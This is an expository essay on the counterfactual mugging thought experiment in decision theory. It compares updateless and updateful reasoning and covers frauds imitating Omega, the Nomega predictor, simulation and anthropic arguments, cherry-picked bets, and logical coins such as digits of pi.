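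Doubt about Omega may also lead people to refuse, even though Nesov rules it out by making Omega completely honest. One commenter on Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* posted a message in Omega's name asking every reader for $100, and another answered, "I don't believe you." Refusing to give money to strangers with elaborate stories is a sensible habit, and people may find it hard to set aside in a thought experiment. Reluctance that comes only from this habit is not an argument against paying the Omega that Nesov describes.

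Finally, you could object that you never agreed to the deal, which is true under Nesov's conditions. One commenter called Omega's request unreasonable because the game rewards a commitment made before the toss, but Omega asks for one afterward. Another, more sympathetic to Omega, said that it had predicted you would accept such a good bet, had placed it for you, and was now asking you to cover the loss.

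You probably don't owe money just because you would have agreed to a bet. A commenter imagined Omega saying that, because of a quirk in your neurology, you would have accepted a bet of $100 against $46.32, and that you lost. Another commenter replied that he wouldn't pay, because he didn't care what his quirks would have made him do. If that is right, the argument for paying Omega has to be that the bet was a good one, which is the policy argument that people who refuse have already rejected.

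### A losing ticket and a demand for murder

Another example from the same comments tests how much the lack of agreement matters. A company sells 100 lottery tickets at $100 each, with a single prize of $10,000. Buyers have scratched 98 of them and found no winner. The company's van comes to your house while you are out, and your neighbor and best friend Bob buys one of the last two tickets on your behalf. It loses, and Bob asks you for his $100.

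The ticket had a 50% chance of winning, so it was worth $5,000 when Bob bought it, and buying it was almost as good a bet as Omega's. One commenter said he would owe Bob the money. Another said he would pay because of what the ticket had been worth. Neither thought Bob needed permission first.

Other commenters pointed out that you have a long-term relationship with Bob and want to encourage him to do such things again. Bob might also have let you have the prize even if he had predicted that you wouldn't cover a loss. And he spent $100 of his own money for your benefit, whereas Omega has spent nothing. The example suggests that the lack of an agreement doesn't always excuse you from paying, but people who would repay Bob may be acting out of gratitude or because he lost money, so they can consistently refuse Omega.

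In one variant with higher stakes, Omega asks you to murder 15 people, but might have explained how to build a friendly artificial general intelligence if the coin had landed the other way. A commenter objected that you should then think you are more likely to have gone insane than to be hearing a real request from Omega.

Others answered that insanity is more likely than meeting Omega at all, so the objection would apply equally to the request for $100. The objection also leaves open what you should do if you are sane. Still, it has more practical force when the demand is for murder, because acting on a delusion would then kill 15 people rather than lose you $100.

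Yudkowsky suggested removing the doubt by imagining a world where Omega is a familiar part of life and has long kept such promises. When he pictured other people facing similar dilemmas, he felt much less uncomfortable. He concluded that some of what he had taken for a purely ethical constraint was social.

This change makes Omega easier to trust and lets you compare your behavior with other people's. It may also bring back reputation, which Nesov excluded. We therefore can't tell which of these reduced Yudkowsky's discomfort. But the reward branch is just as unreal when Omega is familiar, so at least part of his discomfort must have come from something other than that unreality.

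In Leong's high-stakes version, Omega would have saved your life if the coin had landed heads, but it landed tails, and Omega now asks to cut off your hand. Demski compares this to helping someone who would accept great harm to save your life because they trust you to do the same. He considers losing the hand a good trade because your life could just as easily have been at stake. Leong replies that this argument won't persuade someone who doesn't care about people in branches that never happened.

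### Paying $100 but refusing more

Someone who pays the $100 but refuses a larger demand may be following the better policy both times, because an extra dollar is usually worth less to people the more money they have.

For example, suppose she has $60,000 and values every doubling of her wealth equally. Omega asks for $59,400 after tails and offers $5,940,000 after heads, so the prize is still 100 times the payment. Winning would multiply her wealth by 100 and losing would divide it by 100, so before the toss, paying and refusing are equally good for her, even though paying has an average return of almost $3 million. If Omega asked for slightly more, an updateless agent with her preferences would refuse.

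She might refuse to kill because she thinks killing innocent people is impermissible even for a large benefit. In that case, she would not have agreed to it before the toss either. Killing would also harm 15 other people, whereas the $100 is hers to risk. Another possible reason for refusing is that the larger demand makes her doubt Omega or herself.

None of these reasons clearly applies when Omega asks for a hand. Many people would accept a policy of giving up a hand after tails if it would save their life after heads. If someone would have accepted that policy before the toss, trusts Omega and has no moral objection, then refusing to give up her hand after tails conflicts with the principle that she should always follow the policy that was best before the toss.

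But she may be only partly convinced of that principle. As Leong points out, an argument might persuade someone to part with $100 without persuading them to undergo torture. Let c be her confidence that the ex ante comparison is the right one. If it is, paying gains her $4,950, and if it isn't, paying loses her $100. She should pay if

c × $4,950 > (1 − c) × $100,

which is true when c is above about 2%. Leong mentions a chance of 1 in 50 that your analysis is wrong, and this is just enough: 0.02 × $4,950 is $99, and 0.98 × $100 is $98.

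Suppose that she regards losing her life as ten times as bad as losing a hand. By the ex ante comparison, giving up the hand is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5 hands, so she needs to be about 18% confident to give it up. Someone who is 10% confident can pay the $100 and keep her hand without contradicting herself. This reasoning assumes that she can measure the stakes on the same scale under both views. It gives someone who thinks refusing is probably right a reason to pay. But, as Leong says, a rule for acting under doubt, though useful in real life, doesn't help you find out which view is correct.

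### Reasons that do not require being updateless

In *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT*, Stastny (2023) asks what could lead someone who isn't already updateless to behave as if she were. One answer is an advance commitment, but people can also have reasons to pay that don't depend on one.

The simplest other reasons to pay are repetition and reputation. If you expect to meet Omega often, and refusing today would lead it to predict that you will refuse later, paying today protects your future winnings. An updateful agent can accept this reason because it concerns only future payoffs. Nesov excludes it by stipulating a single meeting.

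You might also pay because you care about the person you would have been in the reward branch. Stastny describes this as having intrinsic preferences about counterfactual worlds, possibly because you think they exist. You need to care only a little. If you count both branches equally and value a dollar for that person at more than one cent of your own, their $10,000 outweighs your $100. You also have to accept that your choice has implications for what happens in that branch, even though it can't cause anything there. This reason applies only to people who care about their counterfactual selves, and Leong asks why anyone should care about people who aren't real. Even if they are real, he says, we can imagine an agent who doesn't care about them, just as we can imagine one who enjoys being hit on the head with a hammer.

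Alexander connects the problem to the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed judging the rules of a society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position you will hold in it. Alexander imagines a poor person telling a rich one that God decided which of them would be rich. The poor person says that before God decided, he resolved to give the other charity if he turned out to be rich, but only if he predicted that the other would do the same for him. He now asks for money. Alexander thinks that people who would pay in counterfactual mugging might agree to this as well, if they overlook some complications, such as whether the poor person can predict anyone's thoughts or ever made the resolution.

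Insurance has a similar structure. Someone whose house never burns down doesn't usually think she wasted her premiums, because she was paying for protection in case it did. But she agreed to the policy in advance, and you made no such agreement with Omega.

The charity case is also easier to accept because a poor person needs the money. You can set aside your knowledge that you are rich because it seems fair to do so, and someone will be better off as a result. Paying Omega may benefit nobody in your branch. A person can therefore endorse Rawls's way of thinking about justice and still see no reason to pay Omega.

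### The thought that you may be Omega's simulation

Commenters on Nesov's post soon suggested another reason to pay. Omega might make its prediction by simulating you, telling the simulated person that the coin landed tails and seeing whether they pay. That person would have the same experiences as you. If you can't tell whether you are the simulation, paying might get the real you $10,000.

With one simulation, this reasoning seems to give the right answer. Suppose Omega runs the simulation only after heads, when it needs a prediction. You then give yourself a 50% chance of being the simulation, and paying is worth $4,950, as it was before the toss.

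Stastny notes that this subtly violates the condition that Omega is honest. Omega has told you that the coin landed tails, but that is false if you are a simulation it is running because the coin landed heads. Strictly speaking, Nesov's conditions therefore exclude this reason to pay.

The reasoning also assumes that Omega predicts your choice by creating a conscious simulation, which the problem does not require. *SUDT* tries to avoid this difficulty by suggesting that you might be a computation that nobody ever runs. What such a computation would choose could still determine what happens in the real world. But few people will be willing to doubt their own existence to that extent.

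You would also have to care about the person outside the simulation. A simulated person who expects to vanish after answering, and who cares only about herself, gains nothing from the $10,000. If you care only about yourself and think you have a 50% chance of being her, paying has an expected cost of $50. Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, finds that when agents are unsure which of several people they are, what they should do depends on whether they are selfish or altruistic toward one another. Someone who refuses because of her indexical values may therefore refuse for the same reason when she suspects she is a simulation.

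In another example from the forum, Omega predicts you without creating a conscious simulation. But if the coin lands heads, a penniless friend named Bill creates one and gives it the experience of hearing Omega ask for money. Bill has no influence on Omega or on your winnings, so it would be strange if his simulation gave you a reason to pay.

One participant said that it wouldn't, because paying gains nothing if you are Bill's simulation and loses money if you are real. The person who devised the example replied that, if Omega is a perfect predictor, you can still tell from what Bill's simulation does whether the real you gets the prize. If you accept this reply, your decision depends on whether Bill simulates you. Otherwise, you need to explain why a simulation's choice counts only when Omega runs the simulation.

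A different forum example shows what can go wrong when you count simulations. Omega asks for $101 after tails. After heads, it gives you $100 if it predicts that you would have paid, and it runs two simulations of you to find out. Before the toss, the policy of paying is worth

0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $101 = −$0.50.

You should therefore refuse. But suppose that you regard yourself as equally likely to be the real person or either of the two simulations. You then have a two-thirds chance of being a simulation, and paying seems to be worth

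2/3 × $100 − 1/3 × $101 = $33.

If you followed this reasoning every time, you would lose an average of 50 cents per game, even though you would expect a profit whenever Omega asked you to pay. With enough simulations, Omega could make much worse bets look attractive.

The error is to give each simulation full credit for the $100. The real person receives it only once, and only if both simulations pay. If each simulation gets half the credit, the sum becomes 2/3 × $50 − 1/3 × $101, or about −$0.33, so you refuse, which agrees with the ex ante comparison. This correction stops the simulation argument from leading you to take the losing bet, but only because you have adjusted the credit to match what the whole policy achieves.

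The same conflict arises without any simulations in a puzzle known on LessWrong as Psy-Kosh's non-anthropic problem. In one version, ten identical copies of you share a bank account. Omega tosses a fair coin and gives green marbles to nine of the copies if it lands tails, or to one if it lands heads. Omega then asks each copy with a marble whether to accept one deal for the whole group, which will take $1 from the account if the coin landed tails or add $5 if it landed heads. The copies think alike, so all those with marbles give the same answer.

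Before the toss, accepting is worth 0.5 × $5 − 0.5 × $1 = $2. A copy who receives a marble should think tails is 90% likely, so accepting seems to be worth 0.1 × $5 − 0.9 × $1 = −$0.40. If she instead takes responsibility for only a ninth of the loss after tails, because nine copies are making the decision, accepting is worth $0.40 and she accepts. A reader of *SUDT* proposed the same kind of correction for a similar case with 1,000 people.

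*SUDT* calls Psy-Kosh's problem a "probably counterfactual mugging" because the marble makes the reward branch unlikely without ruling it out. If you increase the share of copies who get marbles after tails and reduce the share after heads, you come close to Nesov's case. But all the copies are real and they share the money, so only updating on the marble can explain why a copy would refuse, not selfishness or the unreality of the other branch. This makes Psy-Kosh's problem a better test of updating than Nesov's case, though we learn less from it about why people want to keep their $100.

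These difficulties affect all anthropic reasoning, which is reasoning about how likely you are to be one observer instead of another. Stastny thinks they make up most of the case for UDT, because updateful theories depend on anthropic reasoning, which can lead people to accept combinations of bets that are sure to lose. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024) replies that there are independent reasons to form beliefs by the main rules for anthropic updating, so an EDT agent's poor results when acting on those rules are not enough to discredit them. In the $101 example, you could be right to believe that you are probably a simulation and still be wrong to pay.

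## When paying is a good bet and when it rewards a fraud

An updateless agent who is asked for $100 pays only if paying is the better policy under her prior. Nesov's conditions guarantee that it is. If we relax those conditions, refusing can have the higher expected value under her prior, and then even someone who accepts the argument for paying should refuse.

### The general condition

Judged ex ante, paying is the better policy when

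Paying is a good bet when (prior weight of the reward branch) × (how much paying raises the chance of the reward) × (reward) > (prior weight of the losing branch) × (cost).

With a fair coin, the two weights are equal and cancel. If d is the amount by which being a payer raises the chance of a reward after heads, the condition becomes d × $10,000 > $100, so d must exceed 0.01, or one percentage point. Even if Omega is so unreliable that after heads it rewards 52% of payers and 50% of refusers, paying is worth 0.5 × 0.02 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $50 more than refusing.

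When the coin isn't fair, a policy of paying can be a good bet even if Omega asks for far more than it offers. One commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* swapped the amounts, so that Omega asks for $10,000 and offers only $100. With a fair coin, a policy of paying would then lose an average of $4,950. Another commenter replied that it depends on how often Omega asks. If there is a one-in-a-billion chance that it asks for the $10,000, and otherwise it gives $100 to anyone who would have paid, then being willing to pay costs an average of a thousandth of a cent and brings in almost $100. The policy is still a good one for the rare person who is unlucky enough to be asked.

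These weights come from the agent's own prior, which may differ from Omega's. In the comments on *Two Types of Updatelessness*, Demski says you wouldn't want to give up $10 for $1 million in a world you always considered incredibly unlikely just because Omega thought it likely. By the condition above, you should refuse if your prior gave the reward branch less than about a 1 in 100,000 chance.

### How accurate the predictor has to be

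In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) defines a predictor's accuracy in Newcomb's problem as its probability R of being right, which is the same for people who take one box and people who take both. If Omega has accuracy R, then after heads it rewards a payer with probability R and a refuser with probability 1 − R. Paying therefore raises the chance of a reward by 2R − 1, which is more than 0.01 if R is above 50.5%.

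A commenter on Nesov's post reached the same figure for Newcomb's problem with a large prize 100 times the small one. The factor 2R − 1 also appears in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), which describes a test of a learning program on Newcomb's problem with predictors of varying accuracy. With the prizes in that test, taking only the opaque box was the best policy if the predictor was right more than 55% of the time, and the program consistently found the best policy.

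It matters that R is the same for payers and refusers. Suppose nine people in ten would pay, and Omega predicts that everyone will. Omega is right 90% of the time, but it also rewards every refuser after heads, so nobody gains by being a payer.

Even a predictor that is equally accurate about payers and refusers may not give you a reason to pay. Neal argues that a predictor could do moderately well today by using statistical patterns in facts such as a person's age and grades. An Omega that worked this way and was right 60% of the time would reward payers more often than refusers across the population. But if you changed your mind about paying, your age and grades would stay the same, and so would the prediction.

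In this case, paying "raises the chance of the reward" only in the evidential sense. A reward after heads is 20 percentage points more likely if you're a payer, but being a payer doesn't cause the increase. Neal sides with CDT and says people who face a statistical predictor in Newcomb's problem should take both boxes. Someone who agrees with him has no reason to pay a statistical Omega, even if its accuracy is well above 50.5%.

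Neal thinks near-perfect prediction would require simulating a person's thoughts, which is beyond present technology. Nesov's Omega has no such limits. It works out what you would decide, so its prediction would be different if your policy were.

### Frauds who tell the same story

One commenter on Nesov's post warned that if you might mistake a con man for Omega, being willing to pay could lose you money on average. Nesov had told another reader that you commit to giving $100 only in the exact situation he described, not to anyone who asks. But a policy can depend only on what you observe, so if a fraud can show you everything an honest Omega would, you can't have a policy of paying one and refusing the other.

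An invented example shows how many frauds a payer can afford. Suppose that honest Omegas arise at a rate h and frauds at a rate f, and that you can't tell them apart. An honest Omega tosses a fair coin and keeps to Nesov's rules. A fraud tosses nothing, always says that the coin landed tails, and always asks for $100. Each honest Omega adds $4,950 to the expected value of paying and each fraud takes away $100, so paying is worth

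4,950h − 100f.

This is positive as long as f is less than 49.5h, so paying is still the better policy with 49 frauds for every honest Omega.

An honest Omega asks for money only after tails, which is half the time, so at the break-even point there are 0.5 honest requests for every 49.5 fraudulent ones. A given asker then has a 1% chance of being honest, and paying is a good bet if the chance is higher than that. Another commenter on Nesov's post arrived at the same 1% for the chance that Omega is both right and trustworthy.

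Paying can still be a good bet with more frauds around if you can screen some of them out. If every honest Omega would pass a test that only one fraud in ten can pass, you could pay just those who pass and come out ahead as long as f is below 495h.

But f also depends on what you do. A fraud gains $100 by visiting someone known to pay and nothing by visiting someone who always refuses. Suppose that one honest Omega and 10 frauds would normally come to you each year. Paying then seems to be worth $4,950 − $1,000 = $3,950 a year. But if 70 more frauds come because they learn that you pay, it is worth $4,950 − $8,000 = −$3,050, while refusing is worth $0 however many come. So whether paying is a good policy depends on how many frauds would come if you adopted it.

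Secrecy helps here, because an honest Omega can predict that you would pay even if you have never told anyone. Frauds have to guess or hear about it from somebody. (Honest opponents may also change their behavior in response to a known commitment, which is a separate problem.)

A fraud can also promise a larger reward. Paying $100 is a good bet only if the chance that the asker is honest is greater than $100 divided by the promised reward. That threshold is 1% for a reward of $10,000 and 0.01% for $1 million. The commenter who worked out the 1% figure imagined a man in a robe and mask pretending to be Omega, and pointed out that anyone bold enough to do that would hardly hesitate to promise a much larger reward.

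Pascal's mugging, another thought experiment about a stranger who asks for money, uses the same trick. In the version in *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, the mugger first asks an agent how likely he is to keep any promise he makes. The agent says one in a quadrillion. The mugger then asks for 20 units of money and promises to return 100 quadrillion tomorrow. The agent calculates that the promise has an expected value of 100 units and pays. The mugger can repeat the offer until the agent has nothing left.

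The agent's mistake, on this analysis, is to settle on a probability before hearing how much the mugger will promise. A mugger whose first offer is refused can always succeed by promising more, unless the agent's trust falls at least as fast as the promise grows. For example, suppose you give the man in the mask a 0.5% chance of being honest when he mentions $10,000. His offer is worth $50 to you, so you refuse. When he raises it to $1 million, your trust should fall to 0.005% or less. Trust should fall as the promise grows because an honest Omega needs to have the money, while a fraud can promise any sum without having it.

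In one respect, counterfactual mugging suits a fraud better than Pascal's mugging does. Pascal's mugger promises to pay tomorrow, so his victim will eventually find out that he lied. Someone who imitates Omega only claims that he would have paid if the coin had landed heads, so he never owes anything and the victim never sees him break his word. CDT and EDT agents lose nothing to this kind of fraud, because they would refuse to pay even an honest Omega.

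### A predictor that rewards refusing

A predictor just as honest as Omega could also make paying a bad policy. A commenter on Nesov's post called it No-mega, now usually written Nomega. It asks you for nothing, predicts what you would do if Omega asked you for $100, and gives you $10,000 if you would refuse.

The commenter imagined a box with a number p written on it. When you open the box, there is a probability p that Nomega comes out. Otherwise Omega comes out and tosses its coin. Before you open it, a policy of paying Omega is worth (1 − p) × $4,950 and a policy of refusing is worth p × $10,000. Paying is better if

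4,950 × (1 − p) > 10,000 × p,

which means that p must be below 4,950/14,950 = 99/299, or about 33%. (One reply in the thread gives 9/29, about 31%, because it counts the $10,000 as 10 units and the $100 as 1.)

In 2020 a LessWrong user argued on this basis that UDT may tell you to refuse in Nesov's original problem. Before you hear about the game, you have no more reason to expect an Omega than a Nomega. If you give them equal weight, the possibilities are as follows:

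| Possibility | Prior weight | If you would pay | If you would refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omega, heads | 0.25 | $10,000 | $0 |
| Omega, tails | 0.25 | −$100 | $0 |
| Nomega | 0.50 | $0 | $10,000 |
| Average | | $2,475 | $5,000 |

Refusing is better by $2,525. You might want to pay once you learn that the predictor is Omega, but by then you also know that the coin landed tails, so you never know that you are dealing with Omega while the coin could still land either way.

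Several commenters on Nesov's post replied that Omega has now appeared and Nomega hasn't. One said that after Omega turns up, the chance that it exists is about 1. An updateful agent can reason like this, but she will also update on the coin flip and keep her $100. Another commenter objected that an updateless agent isn't supposed to change her weights at all.

*Does UDT really get counter-factually mugged?*, a LessWrong post about this exchange, presents the problem as a dilemma. If the agent updates on meeting Omega, why doesn't she also update on the coin? If she doesn't update, she must choose the policy that is best by her original prior, and that prior may contain Nomegas.

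An updateless agent can still act much as if she had updated on meeting Omega, because in most worlds without Omega her answer makes no difference. But her answer does matter in worlds with Nomega, which decides whether to pay her by predicting how she would respond to Omega. She therefore still counts those worlds at their prior probability when deciding how to answer.

So an updateless agent can dismiss Nomega only if she thinks it was unlikely to begin with, not because it has become unlikely since. If the prizes are equal, Nomega's prior weight must be less than 49.5% of Omega's.

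Some people on the forum have argued that paying is a good bet. One argument appeals to symmetry. For every predictor that rewards you for refusing Omega, you can imagine another that rewards you for paying, and if the two are equally likely, they cancel out. You then have only Omega to consider, who is actually asking. This works only if the two imagined predictors are nearly equally likely, and the argument's only basis for assuming so is that we know nothing about either.

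Another argument for paying is that Nomega takes longer to describe than Omega, because its description has to include Omega's game. Some priors halve a hypothesis's weight for each extra binary digit needed to describe it. Under such a prior, one extra digit would give Nomega 50% of Omega's weight, which is slightly too much for paying to be a good bet, but two would give it 25%, which is low enough. This argument is better than the one from symmetry because it gives a reason to treat the two predictors differently. But it only covers a Nomega that pays $10,000. If Nomega pays $50,000, its weight must be below about 10% of Omega's for paying to be a good bet, so you would also have to say how quickly the weights fall as the prizes grow.

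You could also exclude Nomega by stipulation. One participant in the discussion said that a thought experiment is meant to test one feature of a decision theory, so if other possible predictors interfere with that test, we should change the experiment to exclude them. This is reasonable if the aim is to find out how updateless agents differ from updateful ones, but it doesn't settle what an agent with a broad prior should do.

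Demski makes a related point in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), with the example of an imaginary world of lizards who reward updateful behavior. People who say that UDT pays Omega are assuming that the agent's prior matches the problem as described and that nothing else in that prior would change her choice. Without that assumption, UDT might recommend either paying or refusing.

### Bets chosen because you have lost

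A mugger may toss fair coins and report truthfully how they landed, but still offer you a bad deal. Whether the deal is good depends on how he chose which bet to offer you.

Omega can already know the result when it offers the bet. Nesov's commenters discussed a version in which Omega won't toss the coin for another thousand years but already knows it will land tails. One of them added the condition that Omega's decision to offer the bet must not have depended on what it knew about the coin. If Omega would have offered the bet only on a coin that would land tails, you never had a chance of winning.

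Between a fair choice and a completely rigged one, the quality of the bet changes gradually. Suppose that a mugger, who can predict you perfectly, tosses several fair coins in private. If any of them lands tails, he shows you that coin and asks for $100. He pays out $10,000 only if all of them land heads and you are someone who would have paid. With one coin, this is Nesov's game. With six coins, the chance of all heads is 1 in 64, and paying is worth

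1/64 × $10,000 − 63/64 × $100 = $58.

With seven coins, the chance of the reward is 1 in 128, and paying loses you about $21 on average. If he keeps tossing until he gets tails, you have no chance of the reward, and paying costs you $100.

Every coin he shows you is fair, and he is telling the truth when he says it landed tails. But he can't truthfully make Omega's other claim, that he would have given you $10,000 if this coin had landed heads. If it had, he would almost certainly have shown you a different one of his seven coins. Nesov's Omega makes this claim and never lies, so the original problem rules out such a mugger. A person who meets a less reliable mugger should ask what the mugger would have done if the coin had landed the other way, not just whether it was fair.

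Economists have studied the same effect in ordinary proposals, such as bills put before a legislature. Ali, Mihm and Siga (2026), in *The Cherry-Picking Trap*, model a proposer who knows which policies are available and a responder who may be unable to judge the one he puts forward. In their example, a randomly chosen policy would benefit the responder by 1 unit on average, and about 86% of policies would leave her better off. But the proposer picks the policy that is best for him. If there are K policies and the responder can't evaluate any of them, her expected gain from accepting is

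2 − (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K).

When the proposer has three policies to choose from, she still gains about 0.17 on average. When he has four, she loses about 0.08 and should reject whatever he proposes. She does worse because he has more choice, even though the policies themselves are no worse.

This freedom can hurt the proposer too. Ali and colleagues consider a case with eight policies and a one-in-four chance that the responder can evaluate the proposal. Both sides would do better on average if someone picked the policy at random, because a responder who couldn't judge it would then be willing to accept. Similarly, an honest Omega that wanted people to pay would benefit from showing them how it chooses its bets.

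The same issue came up in the comments on Demski's post about two types of updatelessness. One commenter described an Omega that searches for complicated false statements and asks you for money because each one is false. He said you definitely shouldn't pay, even if you can't tell in advance that the statements are false.

Demski agreed that some Omegas are "cheapskates" in this sense, but said that a false statement alone doesn't prove that Omega is one. Omega might have picked the statement by a fair process that was equally likely to produce a true one. In that case, you might pay even if the statement is obviously false, because paying is part of a policy that does well on average. So you might have good reason to pay one Omega and refuse another that makes exactly the same offer.

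### Telling a sound policy from exploitation

If you pay after tails, you lose $100 whether you're dealing with an honest Omega, a fraud or a mugger who selects losing bets. You therefore can't tell from that loss alone whether someone is exploiting you.

A better test compares how payers and refusers would do on average, using your prior from before anyone chose the bet, which may be well before the coin landed. The average covers everyone who would approach a person with your policy, including any frauds it would attract, and all the bets they would choose to offer. It also covers predictors, such as Nomega, that would reward or punish you for the policy without asking you for anything. If payers do better, the policy is sound, even though it sometimes costs you $100. If they do worse because frauds lie to you or muggers pick bets you have already lost, those people are exploiting your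 willingness to pay.

At Nesov's stakes, if refusers get nothing, paying is a good bet when payers receive more than one reward for every 100 payments, since 100 payments of $100 cost as much as one $10,000 reward brings in. With an honest Omega and a fair coin, they receive one reward per payment on average. The mugger with six coins gives out one for every 63 payments, and the mugger with seven gives out one for every 127. If refusers also receive money, from a Nomega or from an Omega that often predicts wrongly, you have to subtract what they get from what payers get.

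If predictors like Omega were common, people could check a predictor's claims against records of what payers had received. An updateless agent could use these records too, by adopting a policy of paying only when they show enough rewards, though she would have to allow for the chance that a fraud had forged them. If she meets an unfamiliar predictor only once, she has no records to consult and must rely on her prior about who makes such requests and why. Paying a stranger who came to your door today claiming to be Omega would be a bad bet, because swindlers are common and nobody is known to have received $10,000 for a payment they would have made if a coin had landed the other way.

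## When the coin is a mathematical fact

Omega can run the same game without a coin. Later in 2009, Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* described an Omega that has just worked out the 10,000th decimal digit of pi and found that it is 8. An odd digit counts as heads and an even digit as tails, so Omega asks you for $100.

If you have never worked out this digit, you are logically uncertain about it, which means you are unsure of something that follows from what you already accept. The definition of pi determines the digit, but you haven't calculated it. About half the known digits of pi are even, so 0.5 is a sensible probability, and a policy of paying is again worth $4,950 on average. A mathematical fact used in place of a coin toss is called a logical coin.

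Standard probability theory doesn't allow that 0.5. It requires you to be certain of anything that follows from your certainties, so a person who is sure of the axioms of arithmetic should already be sure of every digit. Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, relaxes this requirement and develops rules for people who don't know all of logic, including how they should change their probabilities when they learn a logical fact. Someone who learns that the digit is even will then give the reward branch a probability of zero, like someone who has seen tails. An updateless agent has to decide whether to set aside this kind of learning too.

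### A reward branch that contradicts arithmetic

A coin that lands tails could have landed heads, and you can describe a world where it did without contradicting yourself. Describing a world where the digit is different would involve a contradiction, so the reward branch was impossible even before Omega did the calculation.

Nesov thought people make too much of this contrast. To decide what to do, you only need to reason about what would happen in each case. As long as you don't know the answer, you can do that for an odd digit as easily as for heads.

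An Omega that used the next digit of pi, which is 5, would owe you $10,000 if you would have paid after an even digit. It has the harder task of working out what you would do on finding that this digit is even, although any correct check would show you a 5. In classical logic, everything follows from a contradiction, so "if this digit were even, you would pay" and "if this digit were even, you would refuse" are both true.

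Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, call suppositions of this kind counterpossibles. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) explains that UDT needs them even when no Omega is involved. A program that compares policies has to work out what would follow if it chose a policy it will not choose, and for a deterministic program that supposition is also a contradiction. The paper found no satisfactory way to reason about such cases.

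Nesov proposes that Omega edit your reasoning. It finds the step that holds the result of your calculation, changes "odd" to "even" and runs the rest. A commenter asked what Omega should do if the fact were that 0 is even. Nesov replied that this knowledge affects so much of a person's thinking that the edit would be hard, though he still thought it possible. The commenter concluded that there is no objective answer to what you would do in an impossible case, and that Omega's verdict would depend on how Omega happens to work.

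Omega could instead tell a simulated version of you that the digit is even and see whether it pays. This test has a definite result, but you can then avoid ever losing money by checking the digit yourself and paying only if it is odd. If the digit is even, you keep your $100. If it is odd, the simulated you hears "even", checks, finds that the digit is odd and pays, so the real you collects $10,000. Before you know the digit, this policy is worth $5,000, which is $50 more than always paying. So the dilemma arises only if Omega supposes that your own check also came out even.

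### Paying because 2 + 2 = 4

*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, a 2012 LessWrong post, adds a difference between what you can calculate now and later. You have to decide now how you will respond to Omega, when you can't yet calculate the millionth digit of pi, but you will be able to calculate it by the time Omega asks. Paying looks like a good bet now, but to your later self it may seem like giving up $100 because of a fact as certain as 2 + 2 = 4.

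The post nevertheless gives an argument for paying. Suppose an AI can't calculate the digit and has to write another program, P, which can. P will face Omega, and the AI will receive whatever P wins or loses. The only thing that matters about P is whether it pays when asked. Writing a P that pays amounts to accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. An AI willing to bet on unknown digits will accept. If the same AI would refuse to pay once it had P's computing power, it would choose to write a program that acts differently from itself.

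To avoid this mismatch, the AI would need what the post calls a logical prior, a fixed set of weights for mathematical statements that it keeps even after learning which of them are true. It would then have to honor bargains that benefit copies of itself in worlds where 2 + 2 = 5. The post's author found this startling and asked for a way to avoid it.

One commenter suggested that calculating is different from observing. A UDT agent that sees a coin land tails learns which world it is in from a fixed list of possible worlds, while one that calculates a digit learns that some worlds should never have been on the list. The commenter thought the agent should then refuse to pay, because the calculation changes the value of its policies. This gives P a reason to refuse, but the AI that writes P still expects to do better by making it pay.

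The post's author later wrote that logical priors are very likely the right answer to what kind of AI to write, but that it is harder to say whether you should follow one yourself. That second question is harder with a logical coin than with an ordinary one, because someone who refuses to pay can also argue that the reward branch was never possible.

Refusing to learn the digit would not solve the problem either. Suppose someone offers you an ordinary bet in which you name odd or even and win $100 if you are right. If you calculate the digit, you win every time, and if you guess, you win half the time. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, a 2013 post from a meeting at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, looks for an agent that calculates the digit for an ordinary bet and still pays Omega. It proposes that the agent choose a program to run instead of choosing an answer.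 If the agent's prior gives odd and even equal weight, the best program for Omega's game pays, and the best program for the ordinary bet calculates the digit before answering.

The prior in this proposal covers several theories of arithmetic. Some are inconsistent, such as ordinary arithmetic plus a false claim about the billionth digit of pi. The agent's designer still has to decide which theories to include and how to weight them.

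### How much mathematics to ignore

The difficulty is easiest to see when Omega uses a familiar fact. Suppose it asks for $100 because the first digit of pi is 3, and says it would have paid you $10,000 if that digit had been even. You have known that pi begins with 3 for as long as you have known what pi is. To give the reward branch any weight, you would have to judge the offer as someone who had never heard of pi, but such a person wouldn't understand the offer.

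When the offer depends on the trillionth digit, you can understand it without knowing the digit, so the obvious time to judge it is before you learn the answer. If you instead use everything you could calculate by the time Omega asks, you will turn down a bet you would have welcomed earlier.

A question about whether a large number is prime has no such obvious point, because you can know part of the answer. Suppose Omega picks a number at random from those close to 10^100. It gives you $10,000 if the number is prime and you are a payer, and asks for $100 if it isn't prime. Paying is a good bet if the chance of a prime is above 1 in 101, but only about 1 in 230 numbers of this size is prime.

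| What you take into account | Chance of a prime | Value of a policy of paying | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the size of the number | 1 in 230 | −$56 | Refuse |
| It is also odd | 1 in 115 | −$12 | Refuse |
| It is also not a multiple of 3 | 1 in 77 | $32 | Pay |
| A full test shows that it isn't prime | 0 | −$100 | Refuse |

The better policy changes from refusing to paying and back again as you use more mathematics. To defend paying, you would have to explain why you should consider divisibility by 2 and 3 but ignore the full test.

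Demski uses primality to make this point in the comments on *Two Types of Updatelessness*. He wants an agent to know little enough mathematics that it pays Omega, but enough to understand the problem and not act randomly. He sees no natural place to draw that line, and asks how many rules of thumb about primes the agent should be allowed to use.

Another participant suggested looking at how Omega chose its question. You are unsure which number Omega would pick, and you can use that uncertainty without pretending to know less mathematics than you do. In the example above, the reward branch becomes the case where Omega picks a different number that is prime. The chance of that is 1 in 230, so you should refuse. Nesov had similarly suggested treating the position of the digit of pi as the random element. This approach also protects you from a mugger who searches for digits on which you will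 lose.

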